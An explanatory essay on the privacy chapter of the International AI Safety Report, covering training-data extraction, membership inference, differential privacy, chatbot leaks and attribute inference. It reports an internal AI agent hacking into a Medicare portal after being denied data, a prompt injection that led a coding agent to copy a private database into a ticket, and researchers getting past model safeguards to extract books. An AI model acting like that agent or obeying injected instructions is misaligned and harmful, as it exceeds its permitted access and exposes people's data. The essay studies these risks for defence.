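# Privacy risks of general-purpose AI in the International AI Safety Report

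## What does the report say about privacy, and why does it call the risk systemic?

General-purpose AI systems such as ChatGPT can perform a wide variety of tasks, unlike a spam filter, which has a single function. Developers train the underlying models on very large collections of text and images, much of it from the public web, which contains many facts about people. Users give the finished systems more personal information when they ask about their health or let an assistant read their phone. Privacy risks arise from the training data, from what users share, and from people who use AI to find out things about others.

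In November 2023, governments at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park, England, agreed to support a shared scientific report on the risks of advanced AI. The first full version, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), came out in January, before a further summit in Paris. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired the work, and 96 experts contributed. Thirty countries, the OECD, the European Union and the United Nations nominated the members of an advisory panel, but independent experts had full discretion over the content. The report covers evidence from before 5 December 2024 and recommends no policies, because the experts thought policymakers should make those choices.

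The International AI Safety Report sorts risks into malicious use (people use AI to cause harm), malfunctions (AI causes harm that nobody intended) and systemic risks. It lists privacy as a systemic risk, along with labour market disruption, the international divide in AI research, market concentration, environmental damage and copyright infringement.

### Privacy and its three groups of risk

The International AI Safety Report defines privacy as the right of a person or group to control how others access or process their sensitive information and activities. Under this definition, a company that trains a model on someone's medical history without permission has infringed their privacy, even if nobody reads it.

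The interim version, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), came out eight months earlier and defined privacy more narrowly, as a person's control over others' access to sensitive or personal information. It did not sort privacy risks into groups. It covered models that expose their training data and people who abuse AI to identify or track others, but it had only one sentence on leaks during use, which said that chatbots that learn from conversations might repeat one user's words to another. The 2025 report makes these leaks a separate category. By then, phone assistants and medical tools had begun to handle private data while running.

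Training risks, the first of the three groups, come from collecting personal data and training a model on it. For example, if someone posts a photo of a friend on Facebook with a comment about her, and a developer collects the page, the friend's data ends up in the training set without her consent. Models memorise some training examples closely enough to reproduce them, and researchers have reconstructed entire examples from some models.

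Use risks come from the information that a system handles while people use it. For example, a model has no information about a particular patient, so a clinical support tool fetches the patient's record and adds the relevant parts to the text that the model reads (called retrieval-augmented generation). The tool may then search the web or a medical database before it answers. The record can leak in the answer, and the International AI Safety Report warns that the risk of a leak to third parties rises substantially once data, or insights from the data, leave the device.

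Intentional harm risks come from people who set out to violate someone's privacy. A stalker can use a model to search public posts and stolen databases for information about one person, work out where a photograph was taken, and write phishing messages tailored to the target. According to the report, AI can infer personal attributes more cheaply, faster and on a larger scale than a human investigator can.

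The scheme sorts risks by two different criteria, because training and use are stages in a system's life, while intentional harm is a motive. An attack that extracts medical records from a model's training data therefore belongs in two groups. This matters little in a survey, but the same mixing of criteria is a problem for the report's use of the word "systemic".

In its chapter on risk management, the International AI Safety Report uses a chart to match countermeasures to the three groups, and ranks the countermeasures within each group by relative feasibility.

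| Group | Countermeasures, in the chart's order |
|---|---|
| Training risks | Data minimisation (keeping only the data that a purpose requires), transparency and documentation; removal of personally identifiable information; privacy-preserving training |
| Use risks | Models and data on the user's own device; secure cloud deployment; strong cryptography |
| Intentional harm risks | General cybersecurity; verification and credentials on the web; ensuring that nobody uses AI for stalking or cyberattacks |

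The order appears to run from easiest to hardest, since the text says strong cryptography cannot yet be applied to general-purpose AI. The last entry in the bottom row is an aim rather than a method, and the text gives little detail on it. The writers expect better technical safeguards to prevent some of this abuse, and otherwise refer the reader to their pages on malicious use.

### Two definitions of systemic risk

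The *International AI Safety Report* defines systemic risks in its glossary as broader societal risks of developing and deploying general-purpose AI, beyond the capabilities of individual models or systems, and gives privacy infringements as an example. The core of the definition's wording comes from *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety*, a call for grant applications from the AI Security Institute, a UK government body. The call describes a field of research that the Institute wanted to fund and gives no test for classifying risks. It lists misinformation, critical infrastructure, the labour market and infrastructure for AI agents as example topics, but not privacy.

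The list of systemic risks did not come from the definition, either. Bengio's Interim Report already had the same six headings in May 2024, the same month the Institute first announced its grants programme at the Seoul summit. The full version kept the list and added the Institute's wording, which may explain why some entries fit that wording better than others.

In the International AI Safety Report, a risk is systemic because it goes beyond what any one model can do. The EU AI Act gives the term a nearly opposite meaning. Under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental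 rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, from the developer of a model to the firms that build on it.

Privacy nevertheless appears under both definitions. Recital 110 of the EU AI Act, a passage explaining the law's purpose, includes harm to privacy among the risks that "international approaches" have identified.

In March 2025 the difference between the two definitions led to a practical dispute. Independent experts were drafting a Code of Practice, a voluntary document through which companies can comply with the Act, and their third draft put privacy on a list of optional risks. They argued that data protection law and other statutes were better places to address it. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil society organisation, objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). It argued,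 among other things, that the draft departed from an international consensus because the International AI Safety Report recognises privacy as a systemic risk. This argument is weak because it applies the report's definition of "systemic risk" to the Act, although the report says explicitly that the two definitions differ. CDT had a better argument in the Act itself, which mentions fundamental rights in the definition and privacy in the recital.

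Even that argument does not address the requirement that the risk be specific to frontier capabilities. In a statement accompanying the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the final EU Code of Practice, the chairs called this requirement the core component of the Act's definition. Fundamental rights still remained among the types of risk that providers must consider, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The 2026 edition of the safety report moved closer to the chairs' position by covering only risks at the frontier of capabilities, which left privacy outside its scope.

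### Does privacy fit the definition?

Much of the privacy risk does not fit the category of systemic risk. Whether a model reveals its training data is a property of that model, which a tester can establish with a set of queries, and the result would be the same if nobody else used the system. Targeted profiling fits even less well. The ability to infer a stranger's health or location from their writing is a capability of an individual model, and a person who exploits it is engaged in malicious use as the glossary defines it. The International AI Safety Report comes close to conceding this when it directs readers to its pages on malicious use for stalking, deepfakes and the theft of sensitive information. A clinical tool that leaks one patient's record to another during use has malfunctioned.

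The report classes bias as a malfunction, even though bias, like privacy risks, enters through training data and affects whole groups of people. The countermeasures in the chart are also a reason to doubt that privacy risks are systemic, since a single developer or user could carry out most of them alone. Credentials on the web are the clearest exception.

There is still a good case for calling the privacy risk systemic. Many developers draw on the same public web, and the filters that strip personal information from open datasets miss some of it. A fact about one person may therefore enter many models, and removing it from one model leaves it in the others. That person may never have used an AI system. The friend in the Facebook photograph, for example, has no account to close and no contract with the developer. As with pollution, each contribution to the harm may be small, but many people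 are affected and it is hard to tell which source is responsible.

The International AI Safety Report also gives an example that clearly fits its definition of systemic risk. If AI agents become indistinguishable from people online, society may need a way to tell the two apart, which could lead to mass identification and then surveillance. This could happen without any model leaking information or anyone misusing one.

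The label "systemic" therefore fits the collection of data without consent and the general loss of anonymity, but it poorly describes the leakage of one model's training data or the profiling of one victim. The difference matters in practice because a regulator can require a developer to test a model for leakage before release, but testing a single model won't show how many other developers hold the same person's data.

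### Conflicting statements about the evidence

On the question of how much harm has already occurred, Bengio and the other writers make several statements that do not sit easily together.

| Where | Statement |
|---|---|
| Key findings | Privacy violations are among the harms that are "already well established" |
| Executive summary | Researchers have not found evidence of widespread privacy violations |
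| Summary box of the privacy section | Systems sometimes leak sensitive information; new risks in health care and workplace monitoring have not materialised at scale; even documented leaks can be hard to trace |
| Body of the privacy section | Researchers have not found evidence of explicit privacy violations; no major vendor has reported a high-profile leak |

The key findings and the executive summary are compatible if they differ only about scale. Privacy violations happen, but nobody has shown that they happen in large numbers. The summary box is consistent with this reading.

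The sentence about "explicit" violations is harder to reconcile with the rest of the report. At face value, it means that there is no known case, and a harm without a known case is not well established. The sentence is consistent with the executive summary if the summary means only that experiments have shown that models can leak information, not that there are known victims. But that reading doesn't fit the key findings, which refer to harms and list privacy violations alongside scams and non-consensual intimate imagery, which have actual victims.

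The sentence could also be defended by reading "explicit" as deliberate or legally proven, which would leave room for less overt violations such as training on personal data without consent. That reading is possible, but the International AI Safety Report does not define the word. Its discussion of privacy also includes harm from deepfakes, and it states elsewhere that incident reports of harm from fake content are common. The sentence can be true only if deepfakes count as malicious use and not as a privacy risk.

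The sentence is also weakly supported. The International AI Safety Report treats the vendors' silence as meaningful because most jurisdictions require companies to disclose breaches of personal data, but a company can disclose only the breaches it has noticed. The report adds that regulators increasingly enforce privacy law against companies that use AI without safeguards. Neither of the two items it cites is evidence about general-purpose AI, since one concerns social media and video streaming companies and the other concerns Ring, a maker of home cameras.

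The executive summary's wording is the most defensible of the four. Bengio's Interim Report was more careful still, stating that there were no well-documented cases of chatbots leaking one user's interactions to another. That claim is about a specific kind of event, so a single good counterexample would refute it. The bolder wording has been used more in arguments. In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil society groups quoted the "well established" line from the key findings against the draft Code.

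### Why privacy harm is hard to measure

The lack of evidence is reassuring only to the extent that people would notice privacy violations, and the International AI Safety Report gives reasons to doubt that they would. A long time can pass between the collection of data and the deployment of a model, so harm from training may appear only much later. Victims are often unaware of a violation. Nobody tells a woman that a stranger has inferred her illness from her posts, and unauthorised processing often does no noticeable harm in the short term. When information does surface, investigators struggle to establish where it escaped, because data often pass through several devices and parts of the supply chain. Someone who finds her address in a chatbot's answer cannot easily tell whether the model memorised it or the system just fetched it from the web.

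The effects of these obstacles multiply. Suppose that victims notice one violation in ten, that investigators trace one in ten of those to an AI system, and that one in ten of the traced cases reaches the public record. Researchers would then see one violation in a thousand. If the fraction at each step were one half, they would see one in eight. Nobody knows the real fractions, so a short list of incidents could reflect either a small problem or a large one. The difficulty of detecting violations is also not evidence that undetected ones are common.

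The International AI Safety Report says it is hard for policymakers to choose the right type and size of intervention without knowing the scale of the harm, and to win support for acting early when the people affected have not yet felt its effects.

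## How much personal data can be recovered from a trained model?

Privacy violations are hard to count, but researchers can more easily measure the leakage of training data by querying a model and comparing its output with its training text. These tests show that models store some personal data word for word. How much a stranger could recover depends mostly on how often the data appeared in the training text and how the developer used the data.

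### Why models store rare text

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce a quantity called the loss. For a document with the tokens x₁ to xₙ, the loss is

L(θ) = −log ∏ᵢ f_θ(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where θ stands for the parameters and f_θ is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. The higher these probabilities, the lower the loss. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, point out that the best possible solution would be to memorise what follows every passage in the training data.

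Models have too few parameters to store all their training text, and predicting most text doesn't require storing it. Grammar and common knowledge are enough to predict much of a news article. But a model can reliably predict the last four digits of someone's phone number only if it has stored them.

Memorisation means that a model's parameters hold information about a specific training example. Extraction means recovering that example, usually by querying the model. Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in the training data. The answer is only yes or no, but it can still be sensitive. For example, if a hospital trained a model on the records of cancer patients, a yes reveals that the person was diagnosed with cancer.

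### What researchers extracted

Carlini, Tramèr and their co-authors tested GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of text from the public web. They used it to generate a large amount of text and picked out 1,800 passages to which it gave a suspiciously high probability, for example compared with a smaller model. Of these, 604 were copies of training text. Most were material such as news stories, log files and licences, but 46 contained people's names outside a news story, and 16 contained the contact details of private individuals. The team did not search for anyone in particular. The 16 cases prove that such leaks are possible, but they can't be used to estimate how common such leaks are.

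GPT-2 was much more likely to reproduce text that was repeated in its training data. One page in that data listed the same Reddit links many times. The full-sized GPT-2 reproduced every link in the test that occurred at least 33 times on that page, while the smallest version reproduced none. GPT-2 also reproduced some text that the original websites had since taken down.

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, replaced this search with a systematic test, for which they needed a formal definition. Let f be a model, s a string and k a number of tokens. The string s counts as extractable with k tokens of context when two conditions hold for some string p that is k tokens long:

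- the training data of f contain p immediately followed by s;
- f, when given p, outputs s under greedy decoding (it always picks the most probable next token).

By this standard, GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, had memorised at least 1% of the Pile, a public collection of 825 gigabytes of text. The team then used a sample with many repeated passages to measure what increases memorisation. A model ten times larger completed 19 percentage points more of the sample. The six-billion-parameter model completed 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. Passages that occurred more often in the training data were also easier to extract. A model can complete some predictable text without having memorised it, so the team ran the same passages through GPT-2, which was trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6%, compared with 40% for a similarly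 sized model trained on the Pile. *Shared Path* (2025), a later study of multilingual models, found the same effects of context and size, with a few exceptions.

This test is close to a worst case for privacy because the researchers gave the model the exact words that precede a string in the training data. Someone who has the words before a phone number on a web page can usually read the number there too.

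Image generators also memorise some of their training images. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) reports a test of Imagen, a Google model with two billion parameters, on the 1,000 captions repeated most often in its training data. Imagen had memorised 23 of the images paired with these captions. This rate was significantly higher than for Stable Diffusion, a publicly available model. It would presumably be much lower for photos that occur only once in the training data.

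The highest recovery rates for personal data come from fine-tuning, in which a company trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset of its own. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on European Court of Human Rights cases, emails from the energy company Enron and reviews of healthcare facilities, then tried to recover personally identifiable information (PII), such as names, without using any knowledge of the data. From a version with 774 million parameters, it recovered 23% of the PII in the court cases, 14% in the reviews and 7% in the emails. Only about 30% of the PII generated by the model trained on court cases appeared in those cases, so an attacker could not be sure that any single item came from them.

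### Why membership inference is weak when extraction works

Researchers usually score membership inference attacks by AUC, the chance that an attack ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training data. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested five attacks on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile. No attack scored above 0.6 except on computer code.

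"Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?" gives two reasons why it is hard to tell whether a document was in the training data. Developers usually train on each document about once, and a single document has little effect among so much data. Text outside the training set also overlaps with text inside it, because people quote and repeat each other. In Wikipedia articles from outside the training set, an average of 32.5% of seven-word sequences also appeared inside it. Some earlier papers reported much better results, but they compared older training text with newer text from outside, so their attacks may have detected only the difference in date.

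An AUC near 0.5 is compatible with successful extraction because the AUC is an average over all records, while extraction attacks target the few that are memorised. Suppose a model has memorised 1% of its training records perfectly and the other 99% leave no trace. An attack that always recognises the memorised records and guesses on the rest has an AUC of 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505, which is barely better than guessing, even though 1% of the records are fully exposed.

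The attacks that Duan and colleagues tried used fairly little compute, so stronger ones might have worked. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested this with one of the strongest known methods, which trains many similar models, some with a given record and some without, and compares the results. The team trained more than 4,000 models with up to a billion parameters. Under normal training conditions the AUC never reached 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.553. When they trained a small model twice on half of the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. An outsider would need a great deal of compute to repeat this attack on a commercial model.

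Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between how vulnerable an example was to membership inference and whether they could extract it, so a model that passes one test may fail the other. Lukas and colleagues got a different result with fine-tuned models. Membership inference reached an AUC of 0.96 on the court cases, and the sentences it identified as training data were usually also the ones from which the team could reconstruct PII.

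Models' limited storage capacity is a theoretical reason to expect weak results on the average record. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measure memorisation by how many fewer bits a text takes to encode with the model's help than with general knowledge of the language alone. To find the maximum, they trained models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with eight billion parameters can hold about 29 billion bits. If it was trained on 15 trillion tokens, as was one recent model that they mention, that is about 0.002 bits per token.

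The model therefore retains almost nothing from the average document. But a ten-digit phone number takes only about 33 bits, so the same model could hold more than 800 million of them if it stored nothing else. Because of this limit, the model cannot memorise all its training data, but it could still memorise any particular fact in it.

The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is one of several estimates of how much a model can memorize. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) estimated about 0.8 bits per parameter for models that learned random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured 2.00 bits per parameter in one adapter, a small set of extra parameters for fine-tuning, and treats its estimates as lower bounds. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of two to four bits, based on earlier work. Even at the lowest estimate, a general-purpose model could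 store a great many phone numbers.

Membership inference also improves when an attacker can pool evidence from many documents. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) argues that it works on language models only under this condition. That makes it more useful to a publisher with thousands of articles than to a person who wants to know whether a model was trained on one page about her.

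### Famous books and private facts

Companies train their commercial chatbots to refuse some requests and often filter the output, so results from open models may not carry over. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) gave early evidence that such safeguards can fail. It describes attacks that extracted training text from ChatGPT. About 17% of the outputs that the researchers tested contained memorised personal data, such as names, email addresses and phone numbers. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover whole books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. In their best runs, they recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to get around the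 safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, but not those of Gemini or Grok.

These are the most striking numbers in the field, but they are not typical. The team mostly chose books that an open model was already known to have memorised, and most experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. Newer models have since replaced all four. Still, the results show that memorised text can remain in a model that refuses to reproduce it.

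Private facts are less likely than famous books to be quoted on many web pages, so a model's recall of a famous book is a poor guide to its recall of private facts. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested private facts directly, using names, email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages from the public training data of three models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. When they gave the largest model the text that came just before each item, it produced 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. When they gave it the person's name or similar details instead, the rates fell to 0.06% and less than 0.01%.

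Even these rates overstate memorisation. In most of the successful cases, the prompt already contained most of the answer, such as a name that the email address was based on or a fax number one digit away from the phone number. When Luo and colleagues excluded these cases, recovery fell to nearly zero in every language. This control may be too strict, since a model can also memorise an address that is easy to guess. A correct guess exposes the person just as much, but the model can infer it without memorised data, so removing the person's page from the training set would not prevent it.

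Some evidence suggests that ordinary queries miss part of the personal data a model holds. In *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models*, Marchyok, Coalson and colleagues (2026) altered the internal signals of several models as they generated text. The models produced substantially more personally identifiable information (PII) than with existing prompt-based methods. The method requires access to a model's internals, so it is mainly a concern for models that anyone can download.

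Strangers can recover long passages of famous books from commercial models, and the attack on ChatGPT shows that they can also recover real people's contact details. But that attack, like the one on GPT-2, recovered whatever the model happened to reproduce. Nobody has shown that strangers can routinely get a commercial model to reveal memorised facts about a private person of their choice. The most likely reason is that famous passages are repeated more often in training data than facts about private people. This suggests that the people most at risk are those whose details many sites have copied, such as a victim of harassment whose address circulates on forums. The International AI Safety Report is right that researchers have reconstructed entire training examples, but it does not distinguish personal data from other text, so a reader could easily take evidence about text in general as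 evidence about personal data.

### Removing personal data before training

The International AI Safety Report describes removing personally identifiable information from training data as feasible and cost-effective, though incomplete. Automatic taggers detect this information but miss some of it. Lukas and colleagues report that a modern tagger found 97% of names in clinical data but only 80% of care unit numbers. No public tagger recognises descriptions of a person's appearance. Details that look harmless can also identify someone when combined. Gender, birth date and postal code together uniquely identify between 63% and 87% of the US population.

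Repetition increases memorisation, so developers can also delete duplicate passages from the training data. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, reports that this reduces memorised text by up to a factor of ten and improves overall performance. However, it does not remove facts repeated in different words, and Carlini, Lee and their co-authors found that models still memorised some passages with only a few copies.

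### Differential privacy

Differential privacy replaces the search for sensitive items with a mathematical guarantee. A training procedure M has this property if the following holds for all datasets D and D′ that differ in a single record, and for every set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

D is the data with a woman's record, and D′ is the same data without it. M(D) is the model trained on D. S could be the set of all models that reveal her phone number when asked. Pr is probability, which is needed because training uses random noise, and e is the constant equal to about 2.718. Epsilon (ε) sets how much her record may change the probability of getting a model in S, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. Delta (δ) is a small extra allowance, which Lukas and colleagues set to one divided by the number of training records.

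If ε is 1 and an outcome has a 1% chance without her record, its chance with her record is at most 2.718 × 1%, or about 2.7%, plus δ. If ε is 8, a common value in practice, e^ε is about 2,981, so the bound for the same outcome is far above 100% and therefore useless.

Measured leakage can still be low at that setting, as Lukas and colleagues found for the court cases. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts new text, so lower is better.

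| Defence | Perplexity | PII recovered | Correct guesses among 100 candidates | AUC of membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 23% | 70% | 0.96 |
| Differential privacy (ε = 8) | 14 | 3% | 8% | 0.5 |
| PII removal | 16 | 0% | 1% | 0.82 |
| Both | 16 | 0% | 1% | 0.5 |

The zero leak counts for PII removal overstate how well it works. The researchers used automatic taggers both to remove PII and to count leaks, so an item that the taggers missed would probably be neither removed nor counted.

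Differential privacy reduces accuracy because the training software limits how far any one example can shift the parameters and then adds noise. The model can still learn patterns that occur in thousands of documents, but not those that occur in only two or three. This is intended for phone numbers, but it also keeps the model from learning about rare diseases. Some of the loss is unavoidable, however. When Lukas and colleagues masked the PII in the output of the unprotected model, its perplexity also rose to 14, because a model that cannot produce names is worse at predicting text full of names.

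Differential privacy protects individual records, so a fact that appears in several records can still leak. If five colleagues write emails about Jane's cancer, differential privacy hides the contribution of each email, but the model can still learn the diagnosis from all five. It is hard to decide what should count as one record on the open web, because nobody knows how many pages mention a given person.

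According to the International AI Safety Report, the most promising approach was to take a model trained on public data and adapt it to sensitive data under differential privacy. Later in 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained under differential privacy from the start. Its privacy guarantee (ε ≤ 2) applies to individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, so a fact that appears in many sequences has much weaker protection. Google found no detectable memorisation, but the model performed only about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier, which few companies would accept for a general-purpose assistant.

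### Synthetic data and unlearning

Developers can also train on synthetic data, which another model generates to resemble the real records. The International AI Safety Report warns that highly useful synthetic data may carry as much information as the original and allow mostly the same attacks. Suppose a hospital has one patient with a rare disease. If the synthetic records preserve the link between the disease, her age and her village, anyone who knows her can recognise her. Removing the link makes her safer but prevents researchers from studying it. The trade-off between privacy and usefulness therefore remains, and strong protection still requires generating the synthetic data with differential privacy.

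Machine unlearning is meant to remove information from a model after training, for example when someone asks a company to delete their data. A developer could retrain the model without the record, but retraining a large model is very expensive, so most methods adjust the existing parameters instead. According to the International AI Safety Report, these methods often fail to remove the information completely and can damage the model's other abilities in unforeseen ways.

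It is also difficult to check whether unlearning has worked. A model may fail to reproduce a passage after a short prompt but still produce it after a longer one, as the rise from 33% to 65% in the test by Carlini, Lee and their co-authors shows. Marchyok and colleagues extracted more PII by using the model's internals. A few failed queries are therefore weak evidence that the data has been deleted. Luo and colleagues also point out that some methods edit a model to remove PII it has leaked without checking that it had memorised the PII. If the model only inferred an email address from a name, a developer can block the answer, but there is no stored record to erase.

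## What can AI systems reveal or infer about people in use?

A model can disclose a patient's record that was not in its training data if retrieval-augmented generation adds the record to its input. In a hospital, for example, software splits documents into short passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a doctor asks a question, the software converts the question the same way and adds the passages with the closest numbers to the model's input. Personal assistants can do the same with emails and calendar entries. Many also have a memory, a store of notes about the user kept between conversations.

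The record can then leak in several ways. The provider may keep a log of the conversation, which a thief or a court can obtain. The answer may reach someone who has no right to see the record. If the assistant searches the web, its query may reveal the patient's condition to the search company.

An attacker can also plant instructions in an email or web page that the model then follows as if they came from the user. This is called prompt injection. Mireshghallah and Li (2025) write in *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* that an agent is vulnerable when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. In one case they describe, a malicious user tricked a coding agent into reading a company's private database and copying the contents into a support ticket.

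An AI assistant's memory can leak private information even without an attacker. Suppose a user mentions in March that her sister has an appointment every Tuesday, and in May asks for directions to a cancer clinic for "the Tuesday appointment". Neither conversation alone reveals the sister's illness, but an assistant that remembers both could infer it and mention it in an email to the sister's employer. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) tested six memory systems on 288 invented cases of this kind. The information revealed by the combined memories depended more on how the facts connected than on which facts they contained. A filter that checks each memory separately would therefore miss some of these leaks.

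### What people tell chatbots

The harm from a leak depends on what people have typed. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak et al., 2024) studied WildChat, a collection of one million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Users received free access in return for sharing their chats. An automatic detector found personally identifiable information (PII) in more than 70% of the sampled queries, although WildChat's curators had already tried to remove it. It found PII in 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code.

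The 70% figure probably overstates how much people disclose. Most of the detections were names of people and organisations, and many users were asking for stories, where the detector can't distinguish invented names from real ones. WildChat's users may also be unusual, since people who want to hide an activity from OpenAI have a reason to use a third-party service.

The detector missed sensitive topics outside the usual categories of PII, such as sexual preferences or drug use, which came up in almost 15% of the queries. One user asked how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk for microdosing. The question contains no name or address, so a redaction tool has nothing to remove, but anyone who can link it to the user's account learns about the drug use. The International AI Safety Report cites this study for its statement that redaction alone is not enough, and the study supports it.

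### The claim that no major vendor had reported a leak

The International AI Safety Report states that no major AI vendor had so far reported a high-profile leak of user or commercial information, but OpenAI had reported one in 2023. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* describes a bug in an open-source library that ChatGPT used to fetch stored user data. When a request ended early, the reply could remain in a shared connection, and the next person to use that connection could receive it. Some users saw the titles of other people's conversations. The bug may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window, including names, addresses and the last four digits of card numbers.

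OpenAI believed that very few people's data had reached someone else. The report's claim appears in a paragraph about developments since May 2024, so it may be meant to cover only that period, but as worded it is wrong. The bug also casts doubt on the Interim Report's narrower statement that there were no well-documented cases of chatbots leaking one user's interactions to another. That statement is true only if "chatbot" means the model and not the service, because the model played no part in the leak.

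Several incidents have followed. The table relies on Mireshghallah and Li for the 2025 incidents and on Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) for the Medicare case.

| Incident | Data exposed | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, March 2023 | Conversation titles, some payment details | Product: bug in a software library |
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | Over a million lines of logs, including chats and secret keys | Product: database open to the public |
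| Meta AI, reported July 2025 | Other users' private prompts and the answers | Product: security flaw |
| ChatGPT and Grok, 2025 | Conversations that users had shared by link, over 370,000 of them from Grok | Product: search engines could index the shared pages |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Internal program files and settings, no known personal data | Agent's action |

Although the four product failures could have happened to any messaging service, they are evidence of use risks as the International AI Safety Report defines them, because people tell AI services things they would not post elsewhere. In the DeepSeek case, an outside security firm, Wiz, discovered the open database, which also shows why a vendor's silence is weak evidence of safety.

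In the Medicare case, an internal OpenAI agent itself hacked into the Medicare statistics portal on 19 June 2026. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, was researching medical spending and had failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or other personal information. By that account, the breach exposed no private information, but an agent with the same abilities could do more harm in a system that holds patient records. According to Information Age, OpenAI emailed the responsible agency 83 days after the breach, which illustrates how long an affected organisation can remain unaware of an incident.

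### Inferring what people never said

Secure storage does not protect a fact that someone can infer from public information. This is called attribute inference, and it is older than chatbots. In *Private Traits and Attributes Are Predictable from Digital Records of Human Behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) trained a statistical model to predict personal traits from Facebook likes, using data from about 58,000 volunteers whose traits they knew from profiles and questionnaires. Given one gay man and one straight man, the model correctly identified which was which 88% of the time, and given a Democrat and a Republican, 85% of the time.

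These figures do not mean that 88% of the men such a model labels as gay are gay, because that share also depends on how many men in the group are gay. Suppose 50 people in a group of 1,000 have some trait, and a model correctly classifies 80% of those with it and 80% of those without it. The model will label 230 people as having the trait, but only 40 of them, about one in six, will have it. A false label can hurt someone as badly as a true one, for example if an employer acts on it.

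Language models removed the need to recruit volunteers and train a special model to infer personal attributes from text. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave nine models the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked them to guess eight attributes, including location, age, sex and income. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right 95.2% of the time. Its accuracy was 97.8% for sex, 86.2% for location and 62.5% for income. In one example, GPT-4 inferred that a user lived in Melbourne from a complaint about waiting for a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre common there.

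The team estimated that the models cost about one hundredth as much as human investigators and worked about 240 times faster. People took roughly 112 hours to label the profiles, so a model working at that speed would need about 28 minutes. This supports the International AI Safety Report's statement that AI can infer personal attributes more cheaply and quickly than people can.

The 85.5% figure, however, measures how often GPT-4 agrees with a careful reader when the text contains good clues. It is weak evidence of how well the model guesses without them. The researchers did not know the Reddit users' true attributes, so they scored the models against their own careful guesses. They counted only the attributes they were fairly certain of, which were 1,066 of a possible 4,160 (520 users × 8 attributes), or about a quarter. They also took the comments from forums they had chosen because people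 were likely to reveal personal details there.

Removing explicit details only partly prevented GPT-4 from inferring personal attributes. After Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial anonymisation tool, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%. The tool removed place names but left local slang and habits. Accuracy fell by 41 percentage points for the attributes that the researchers had found easiest to infer, but by only about 8 for the hardest.

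### From a photo or a pseudonym to a person

Newer models can also draw inferences from images. In April 2025, people found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini could often identify where an ordinary photo was taken, even one of a dimly lit bar. Mireshghallah and Li cite this as a sign that anyone can now work out a photo's location. The evidence comes from a social media trend, though, and people are more likely to post successes than failures, so it shows that the ability exists but doesn't provide an error rate.

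The evidence on pseudonymous accounts is better. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, used language models to match accounts belonging to the same person, for example on the forum Hacker News and the professional network LinkedIn. When they required 90% of the proposed matches to be correct, their best method found up to 68% of the people. The best method without language models found almost none. The researchers could only check the Hacker News matches for users who had linked their two profiles themselves, and people who work hard to stay anonymous may be harder to find. Still, a pseudonym now gives much less protection than it did when an investigator had to read every post.

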